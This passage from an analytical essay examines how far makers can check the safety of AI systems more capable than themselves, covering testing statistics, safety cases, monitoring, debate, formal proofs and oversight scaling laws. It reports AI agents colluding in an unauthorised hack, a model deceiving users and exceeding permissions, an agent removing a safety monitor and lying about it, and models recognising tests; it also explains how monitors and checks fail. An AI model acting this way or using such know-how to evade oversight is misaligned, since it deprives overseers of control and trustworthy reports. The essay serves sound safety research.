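| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 17 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,700 years |

A single failure raises the middle requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000. Automated graders can shorten review time, but then the verdict depends on the graders.

Even the middle row is a weak result for a widely used system. A model that does a million tasks a day could still fail at one in 10,000 of them, or a hundred a day. If each failure were a catastrophe, and the makers wanted less than a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a million tasks, they would need a failure rate below one in 100 million and about 300 million trials without a failure to show it. Such testing works for common faults that do little harm, but it can't give much assurance about rare disasters.

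The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the makers write 300 scenarios and reword each one a hundred times, they have 30,000 trials. But if the system's behaviour depends only on the scenario, they have only as much evidence as 300 trials would give, and can rule out only a failure rate above 1%. Making the trials resemble real use is harder still. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, because its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI concluded that tests should match real tasks in length as well as content, and built new tests from the failures. It found that a model that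 did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

That worked because the failures were survivable and staff saw them. The makers of a seed AI also want to know what it would do with a real chance to escape or take control, but they cannot safely give it one. They have to build an imitation, and a more realistic imitation is more dangerous to run.

### Whether imperfect safety is worth having

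If safety cannot be proved and testing has limits, makers must either wait for a better theory or go ahead with imperfect safeguards. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala addressed this choice in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, written no later than January 2013. The essay critiques the plan of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, to develop a complete theory of safe AI and then build a system based on it before anyone else built one without such a theory.

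Fox and Sotala thought the institute would lose that race. The designs of the time were big, messy systems that relied on whatever techniques seemed to work, and a team not constrained by safety would finish sooner. They also doubted that the theory would protect anyone even if it was ready in time. Building a real system would require compromises that the proof did not cover, and the proof might be wrong. One participant in the discussion, a research assistant in cryptography, recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

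The chance that a safety proof is wrong sets a lower limit on the risk. Suppose a theorem gives a system a failure rate of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the theorem is mistaken, in which case the system fails one time in ten. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the chance of a mistake. Proving an even lower failure rate would barely reduce this. The makers would have to check the proof more thoroughly or add safeguards that work even if it is wrong.

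Fox and Sotala preferred a 40% chance of achieving a 40% promise of safety to a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety. The imperfect approach gives a 16% chance of a safe outcome (40% of 40%), compared with 10% for the perfect theory. They proposed working on both at once rather than abandoning theory.

Yudkowsky replied that people who propose imperfect methods cannot tell how good they are. He had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, when he was sure they had none. In his view, only someone who holds a design to a higher standard will examine it closely enough to find the flaw, so a person content with 40% never discovers that the true figure is close to zero. On Fox and Sotala's own numbers, the imperfect method is no longer the better choice once its actual chance of safety falls below 25%. Yudkowsky also denied that he was asking for perfection. He wanted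 to avoid a design in which each self-modification has a small independent chance of distorting the system's goals, because even a tiny chance becomes a near certainty over a billion modifications.

His claim to recognise hopeless ideas is hard for others to assess, but the arithmetic about a billion modifications is sound. It applies to a system that keeps rewriting itself. A seed AI makes no modifications until its makers let it rewrite itself, so the argument is no reason to think that imperfect checks on that first version are worthless. Fox and Sotala had already granted that the long-shot theory would be the right bet if the first general AI were certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation. They disputed that certainty, which depends on the growth rate that Yudkowsky and Hanson could not settle either.

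Later in the discussion, one participant argued that several flawed safeguards must be better than one, unless they all fail together. Another expected them to fail together, because a mind far above human level would find a shared weakness that nobody had thought of. Suppose that a system's training fails to make it safe one time in 100, that a monitor misses one bad action in ten, and that containment fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three happen together one time in 10,000. If whatever gets the system past the monitor also gets it out of containment, the figure is one in 1,000. The second participant's objection is weaker for a system only slightly above human level, because it assumed a mind that could predict its guards' every thought, which such a system could not do.

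### Safety cases

A *safety case* combines such imperfect evidence. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, as Buhl and colleagues note. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI as still in its early stages. Anthropic expects that a full safety case for an AI system could easily run to hundreds of pages, with experimental designs and quantitative estimates.

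The makers of a weak system can argue that it could not do serious harm even if it tried. They can support this argument with ordinary tests of ability, without knowing the system's goals. The argument gets weaker as a system approaches human level, and it mostly fails for a seed AI that can do all of AI research. The makers then have to show that the system does not try to do harm, or that their monitoring and containment would stop it, and both are harder to show than a lack of ability.

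On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as an aspiration. The company doubts that such a case can match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complications.

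The procedure it proposes allows a run to be stopped at several points. According to Bu (卜) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, a colleague who did not help write the case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time. If anyone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI would activate a plan for pausing all the runs that depend on that case.

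The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomed them as far better than existing practice, but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted any attempt at a forbidden action to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it, because the attempt is evidence about what the system would do elsewhere.

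All three people with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November that public agencies or licensed outsiders should test models and have the power to block their training or release. Outsiders would also need a standard to apply. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's argument that international standards could supply shared definitions of high-quality evidence. Until such definitions exist, two careful reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same safety case without either making a mistake.

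### Why a small lead should help

The main reason to believe step 3 is that people can follow work near their own level. A good programmer can usually understand a slightly better programmer's code, given time, and can ask about whatever remains unclear. Auditors catch fraud by equally clever accountants because the accountants have to leave records and the auditors choose which ones to examine. A system slightly above human level would also hide things mostly in ways that people could have thought of, so its makers could practise finding hidden faults by hiding them from one another.

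The makers can study the system in ways that no auditor can study an accountant. They can copy it, return it to an earlier state, and put it in the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed. They can also examine its internal activity while it works. By August 2026, OpenAI was already monitoring its models' internal activity on a large scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it ran classifiers over this activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators. This monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

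A small lead over humans may also make mistakes recoverable. One system slightly more able than a person is no match for a whole society, so its makers might catch it after a failure, correct the fault and try again. If so, they can accept a higher chance of failure, and a few hundred or thousand trials might be enough. But to recover, they must notice the failure in time and still be able to undo it. They cannot undo it once the system has copied itself onto computers they do not control, however small its lead in intelligence.

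### Speed and numbers

"Slightly more able than a person" describes one copy of an AI working at a human pace. More hardware lets the AI run faster and in more copies, so a safety check designed for a single AI near human level may have to work on something more like a large, fast organisation.

OpenAI's monitoring rules show why speed matters. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and that staff should then pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. In that hour, a system that works 50 times as fast as a person could do 50 hours of human work. With 1,200 copies, that becomes 60,000 hours, or about 33 years of full-time work for one person. The monitor may still be able to stop them, but only if it acts automatically and much sooner.

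In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. The incident is much better evidence about how well developers can check their agents than about how the agents would behave in ordinary work, because hacking was their assigned task. Tests of a single agent would not have revealed what hundreds of them would do once they could communicate, and OpenAI took a week to notice the failure, while the argument depends on developers noticing such failures quickly.

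OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concluded that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone, meaning a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, to contain highly capable models. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This tests how models behave together as well as individually, but the verdict then depends on how hard they try.

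### Systems that recognise a test

A system near human level may also notice when someone is testing it. An employee who knows that the auditor comes on Tuesday can behave perfectly every Tuesday. The effect on the testing formula is severe. Suppose that a system recognises a fraction *r* of its tests, never fails in those, and otherwise fails as often as it would in real use. The makers then see a failure rate of *p*(1 − *r*) instead of *p*, and *n* clean trials show only that

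*p* < 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*)).

If the system recognises 90% of its tests, 30,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000, rather than above one in 10,000. If it recognises 99%, they rule out only rates above one in 100. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations for covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to the task, the training cut o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions were less common with it than without it. The researchers could not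 rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

So the 0.4% is the rate in those evaluations, and the rate in real use may be higher, whether or not the models were deliberately trying to fool anyone. The result doesn't show that they were, since training can make a model more careful in situations that look like tests without giving it a plan to deceive.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds above which a run cannot proceed. Such a threshold works only if researchers can detect this recognition. In the Apollo study they could, because the models wrote it in their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The guidelines also withhold that text from automated graders. If a model's score depended on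 how its reasoning looked, training would reinforce innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what the model then did.

OpenAI uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They gave no figures, and the claim supports their proposal for shared limits, but it is also an awkward admission about OpenAI's own products.

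If they are right, a seed AI's lead *g* would grow as its makers gave it more ability, while *L*, the largest lead they could check, would shrink because the system's reasoning would become harder to read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, evidently thinks the tools for checking can be improved. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes a proposal in which he gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of what developers might need before they go beyond certain levels.

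### How checking worked on the Astra models

OpenAI's Astra models are the most recent test of whether makers can check a system that is better than them at some things and worse at others. In September 2026, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, which Zvi quotes, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

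The check worked in this case, because OpenAI found dishonest behaviour in a highly capable model before the public had it and abandoned a release as a result. The case also shows that a newer version can be less safe than the one before, even when the same company builds both within weeks of each other, so a good result for one version does not carry over to the next. The faults OpenAI found were the easiest kind to find, because they were frequent enough to show up in tests.

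OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, which did better on those tests. In October the company disclosed that an agent running on the model had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, The Vanguard USA reports. One incident doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a model can pass a safety check and still behave in a way the check is meant to rule out.

OpenAI hoped to train the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi noted in *AI #196*. Correcting a fault and testing again is normal engineering, but repeated attempts make each pass less convincing. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing, a company that tests five unsafe models has a 41% chance that at least one will pass. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret and using them only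 once.

Yudkowsky had objected to this practice in the discussion with Fox and Sotala. He thought alarms were worth having because they might warn makers early enough to abandon an unsafe approach. He considered it suicidal to fix whatever set off the alarm and then declare the system back on track. That seems too harsh for a model whose failures its makers can survive, and OpenAI's long-running model did become safer after such repairs. But his warning is fair for a model that can recognise tests, because its makers can't tell from outside whether a repair removed the fault or only the alarm.

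OpenAI's safety verdicts on its current models hold only under specific restrictions. It cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the training meant to make a model act as people intend, so during research it relies heavily on limiting what a model can access. It considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access. A system slightly above human level might pass a similar check, in which its makers conclude that it is safe to run with limited access, under a particular monitor, at a set speed and with a set number of copies. But a seed AI has to run experiments, train other models and change its own code, and each permission it needs for that work removes some of the containment on which the verdict depends.

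## Why checking gets harder as the capability gap grows

The fourth step of the argument is that makers cannot check the safety of a system vastly superior to them. One reason comes from fiction writing. The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about something like a mind amplified beyond the human level. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer who could work out exactly what a smarter character would do would be as smart as the character. Makers face the same difficulty when they try to predict a smarter system's actions.

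One reply is that Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim, so they could foresee its win without foreseeing its moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong wiki article, explains the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably has a strength the observer overlooked, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

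This reply is less reassuring about safety than about chess. The programmers knew Deep Blue's aim because they had written the rule by which it scored positions. A language model's aims come from its training rather than a written rule, so its makers have to infer them from what it does. Even knowing the aim tells them only that the system will probably achieve it, but not how. Deep Blue's programmers could expect a win without knowing whether the program would sacrifice its queen. The method doesn't matter in chess, but people who ask a seed AI for a faster chip design care whether it takes over other people's computers to finish the work.

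The programmers could also be certain that Deep Blue would only play chess. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an AI alignment article on the website Arbital, notes that a novice can't foresee a strong chess program's moves but does know that it won't reach out and upset the board. This confidence comes from the program's limited means of affecting the world, so it holds however large the difference in skill, but it would not hold if somebody gave the program a robot arm.

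### Asking the system to explain itself

Makers who cannot predict a system might ask it to explain its decisions. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this cannot work for some decisions of a very advanced AI. His example is a neural network that approves loans using a hundred facts about the applicant. A complete explanation would list every fact and every weight in the network, and nobody would learn anything from it. An explanation that names only the two most important facts is readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He supports this with a result about data compression. No method can shorten every possible file without losing information, so no method can produce a shorter and fully accurate explanation of every possible decision.

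But a checker needs less than a full explanation, because a safety check only has to establish one property of the decisions. For example, the bank can test whether an applicant's stated sex affects the loan decision by changing that one entry on ten thousand applications and counting how many decisions change.

Yampolskiy also points out that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct, and that such proofs can be too long for anyone to read. A chess program might justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. If the opponent has three possible replies to each of the first eleven moves, the proof covers 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play. No person would read them all, but a simple program that contains only the rules of chess could check them in seconds, even if it couldn't play well.

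### Why checking can be easier than producing

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. To split 8,051 into two factors, you could divide it by each prime number in turn, and your 23rd attempt would succeed. Anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with a single multiplication. When the factors are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but a phone can multiply them almost instantly. Multiplication gives the same result whoever proposed the factors, so even a superintelligence could not get a wrong factorisation past this check. For this task the limit of checking, *L*, is infinite.

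Formal proofs have the same advantage. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Finding one may take a genius, but checking it only requires confirming that each statement follows the rules. Designers of proof software therefore keep the final checker small enough for people to inspect, so that larger, less trustworthy programs can search for the proofs.

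Sometimes a checker can save even more work by accepting a small, known chance of error. Suppose an AI reports *C* as the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with a thousand rows and columns. Computing the product by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column *x* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes about three million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the comparison exposes it at least half the time. Twenty such tests take 6% of the work of the ordinary method, and a wrong result has less than a one in a million chance of passing them all. This bound holds however capable the AI is, as long as it cannot predict the random choices.

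*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to people who review a language model's answers. The reviewer accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each of which has a bounded chance of accepting a false claim. How convincing the model sounds doesn't affect the outcome.

### Code with machine-checked proofs

The physicist Max Tegmark wants to use this difference between finding and checking to keep very capable AI under control. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he argued that people should stop planning to deploy their most powerful neural networks and instead use them to discover new algorithms, which the networks would then write as ordinary software with a proof attached. He compared this to learning that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had found a new way to fly a rocket to a space station. People would ask him to write the method as code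 and would then verify it, rather than put him at the controls.

Tegmark calls the technique *vericoding*. A person writes a specification of what the program should do. The AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a separate checker confirms the proof. The person doesn't have to read the program or the proof, both of which may be very long. They only have to trust the checker, which takes about 300 lines of Python.

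Tegmark's team tested whether AI systems could write programs and prove that they met their specifications. The systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When an AI cannot find a valid proof, the checker rejects its program, so the makers lose a program they wanted but do not accept a bad one.

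However, the method checks what an AI writes, not the AI itself. That is enough for makers who want a safe rocket controller. But makers of a seed AI need to know whether the AI itself is safe to run, and it and its successors will probably be neural networks. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into verified code. The talk included no measurements to support this, and there is reason to doubt it. Yampolskiy observes that most people cannot explain how they recognise a face, so some of what a capable mind can do may be impossible to write down as a short program.

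### What a proof leaves out

Even a valid proof offers no protection against a mistake in the specification, and such mistakes are easy to make.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, illustrate formal checking with a traveller who wants a trip to Paris. The budget is $800, and if the traveller flies, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. Their formal version has two conditions:

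- total cost ≤ 800
- if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date

In one example, an agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel booking starts a day too early, so the solver correctly rejects the plan.

Now suppose an AI writes a booking program and proves that every trip it books meets both conditions. The program books the same flight and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 19 March. The checker accepts the trip because the cost is still $750 and 19 March is later than 16 March, but the traveller has nowhere to sleep for three nights. The proof is valid and the checker works correctly. Someone made a mistake when translating the English sentence into a formula. The instruction was for the stay to start *on* the day of arrival, but the formula allows any day *on or after* it. Replacing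 ≥ with = would fix this, but the conditions still wouldn't require a flight home or rule out a hotel fifty miles from Paris.

Such omissions matter more as the program becomes more capable. A simple booking program would choose the obvious hotel for the obvious dates and never trigger the error. One that searches every combination for the lowest price would find cheaper rooms later in the week and exploit the error, without any intention to deceive. So although the proof checker works equally well at any capability gap, the specification becomes less reliable as the system gets better at finding omissions in it.

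Writing formal specifications takes rare expertise, so Zhou and colleagues have language models do it. A model breaks the instruction into small factual questions about what the agent did and answers them from the record of the agent's actions. A solver then combines the answers by strict logic. The method ignores the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive excuse has no effect. In their tests, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was over 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion.

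That is a striking result for a checker a tenth the size of the system it checks, but the researchers decided which agents had been deceptive by a majority vote of three leading AI models that had seen the full record. If an agent fooled at least two of those models, its deception counted as honest work. The experiment therefore shows that a small model with formal tools can largely match the verdicts of much larger ones, but not whether any of them would notice a deception by something more capable than all of them.

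### Debate between AI systems

Nobody has a formal specification for most of what people want from a seed AI, so people would still have to judge it themselves, with whatever help they can get. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for weaker checkers to supervise a stronger system, often with help from other AI systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an error-prone AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without help.

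But an assistant can mislead the person it advises if a particular verdict serves its goals. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* to try to prevent this, by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large, complicated change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function step by step. The second then disputes a single step, claiming that the library used there doesn't behave as the first AI assumes. The first cites the documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes another version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed, without having to understand the whole program.

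Debate can handle very long arguments because each round makes the disputed part smaller. If an argument has a million steps and the critic can always say which half contains the error, twenty rounds reduce the dispute to a single step. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can use such debates to decide questions far too complex for it to solve alone. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

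### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters by breaking an easy question into parts that are very hard to check. For example, it might present 1,000 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, when neither debater can tell which. The honest critic knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess where the error is. A random challenge hits the false subclaim one time in 1,000. Otherwise, the judge examines a true subclaim and decides in favour of the dishonest debater. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It appeared in early experiments on debate without anyone designing it.

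One solution is to make the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with reasonable effort. For a large program, though, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, so the method loses much of debate's appeal.

The 2025 proposal gives the two debaters different jobs. The *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims. The *estimator* says how probable each subclaim is, and doesn't have to find the error. The prover must choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the example, the estimator could give every subclaim a probability of 99.9%. The prover cannot show that any one of these figures is wrong, because it doesn't know where the error is either. But if 1,000 subclaims each have a 99.9% chance of being true, one will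 be false on average, so the estimates do not support a conclusion that needs every subclaim to be true.

The disadvantage is that some correct arguments fail too. If all 1,000 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, lowering each estimated probability by a tenth of a percentage point can put the conclusion in doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument unstable, and an honest prover who relies on it will lose on average. A stable argument survives small errors in the estimates, as when many overlapping tests all indicate that a program works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument whose parts it can solve, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. The method's mistakes should therefore usually be rejections of true claims.

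The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because the definition of stability was wrong. A revision from July 2026 corrects it, but the mistake shows why any estimate of the risk should include the chance of a faulty proof.

An honest estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover it opposes, but not vastly more. Debate therefore still requires a small capability gap, but between the two AI debaters rather than between them and the human judge, who can be far less capable than both. The makers need a second system about as capable as the first and some assurance that it will oppose the first. Two copies of one model would meet the first requirement, but they might cooperate with each other.

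### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Proofs about debate describe idealised systems, so it matters how oversight works with real models. One early line of research concerned training rather than checking. Burns and colleagues (2023), summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), trained strong models on imperfect labels from weaker models to see whether the strong models could outperform the weaker ones. They sometimes did, an effect known as *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

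Weak-to-strong generalisation is possible because the strong model may already have learned the right distinction from its earlier training. If a weak supervisor mislabels one answer in five at random, the rule that best fits its labels is still the correct one. But if the supervisor believes every confident wrong answer, the rule that fits best is to give answers the supervisor will believe. Makers who have only the weak labels cannot tell which rule the model has learned. Weak-to-strong generalisation might therefore help them build a safe system, but it doesn't let them confirm that the system is safe.

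### How success falls with the gap

The most direct attempt to measure oversight against the capability gap is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had 14 language models play four games. In each game one side, the Houdini, tries to get away with something, and the other side, the Guard, tries to stop it. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If *G* and *H* are the two sides' ratings in a game, the Guard's chance of winning is

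1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating is 400 points above the checker's.

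| Game | What the overseen side tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from five other players | Both sides improve, the checkers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Faulty code | Get a hidden fault past a reviewer | The overseen side improves much faster | 10.0% |
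| Wargame | Escape from a fictional AI company | The monitor improves, the overseen side hardly does | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is close to no oversight. The estimates are also optimistic in one respect, because they allow for a series of intermediate checkers, with the number of stages that works best, and a single check could do no better. The estimated success rates fall further for stronger systems.

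The exact percentages deserve little weight. Only 274 points separated the weakest model from the strongest, so every figure for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The overseen models cheated because the researchers told them to, and the wargame was a story in which another model decided what happened. In the coding game, stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, but reviewers caught working faults just as often whether a strong or a weak model had written them. That game therefore shows that stronger models were better at programming, but not that they were better at hiding faults.

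The trends are more useful, because they show what the limit of checking depends on. Let *A* be the checker's advantage at a task, in rating points, over a system with the same general ability as the checker. Let *m* be the number of points the overseen system gains at the task for each extra point of general ability. If the system is ahead by *g* points in general ability, the checker's advantage shrinks to *A* − *mg*. If the makers want the check to succeed with probability *p*, the largest gap they can allow is

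*L* = (*A* − 400 · log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*))) / *m*.

For a check that favours the checker by an invented 1,000 points, the limits are these:

| Required success rate | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,237 | 618 | 309 |
| 99% | 403 | 202 | 101 |
| 99.9% | −400 | −200 | −100 |

The largest lead a check can handle depends on how much risk the makers will tolerate, as well as on the checker and the system being checked. A check that can handle a lead of 618 points when it may fail one time in ten cannot handle even a system equal to the checker when it may fail only one time in a thousand. The limit is then negative, which means that the checker must be more capable than the system.

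When *m* is zero, the size of the gap makes no difference, and the check works either against systems of any ability or against none. *m* was close to zero for the debaters and for the escaping AI in the wargame. The wargame's low success rate is therefore probably due mostly to the difficulty of the monitor's job, and only slightly to the gap.

At some tasks, extra ability eventually stops helping. Engels and colleagues tested their method on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21 beats any opponent, however intelligent. If the makers could turn a safety check into a game that simple, they would not need to worry about the capability gap.

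### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments suggest that the size of the gap poorly predicts whether a particular check will work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic then argued for or against each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compares this setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. The gains below are in points on a 100-point accuracy score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

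| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Solved alone by stronger model | Solved alone by judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

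Debate greatly helped the two judges that were furthest behind the stronger model, but it had no measurable benefit for two that were much closer to it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting the disagreement. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

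Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, so they treat their conditions as a hypothesis. Simpler instructions also halved the gain for the Qwen pair that benefited. A computer could establish the right answer to the tasks, and nobody had trained the critics to mislead the judge. Earlier debate experiments had given mixed results. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser (consultancy) mainly when they could not see the text in dispute, so the debaters may have helped by quoting evidence rather than by exposing bad reasoning. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that when people judged a single adviser, many of their mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the evidence that mattered.

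Greater capability can thus make checking either harder or easier. Earlier research that Elasky and colleagues cite found that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Makers benefit from the better criticism only if they have a trustworthy critic from the same generation as the system.

Sometimes a check fails because the checker doesn't know what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors and found no detectable link between a model's capability and how much it missed, though nine models are too few to reveal a small effect. Telling the monitors what to compare removed 61% of the shortfall. Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found signs that, among small models, how badly training can fool an AI judge depends more on the judge's own quality than on the capability gap, but the data could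 not separate the two.

None of these checkers faced a system far more capable than every available critic, so the experiments don't show that a large gap is harmless. They do show that a checker can fail at a small gap with a poor procedure and do well at a larger gap with a good one. The makers of a seed AI therefore can't use the size of the AI's lead to tell whether their check is reliable. They have to measure how often the check accepts systems they already know are unsafe.

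### One limit or many

The evidence suggests that how large the capability gap can grow before checking fails depends on the task. Factorisations and formal proofs can be checked however large the gap. For finding faults in code, the limit depends on how quickly the system's programming improves and how good the reviewer's tools are. For claims that depend on human judgment, it depends on whether the makers have an honest critic nearly as capable as the system.

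As a general statement, then, the fourth step of the argument is too strong, because people can check some properties of a system vastly superior to them. It is much more plausible as a statement about safety as a whole. A safety verdict depends on many checks, and a dangerous system needs to get past only one of them. If the individual limits are *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to *L*ₙ, the limit for the whole verdict is the smallest:

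*L* = min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ).

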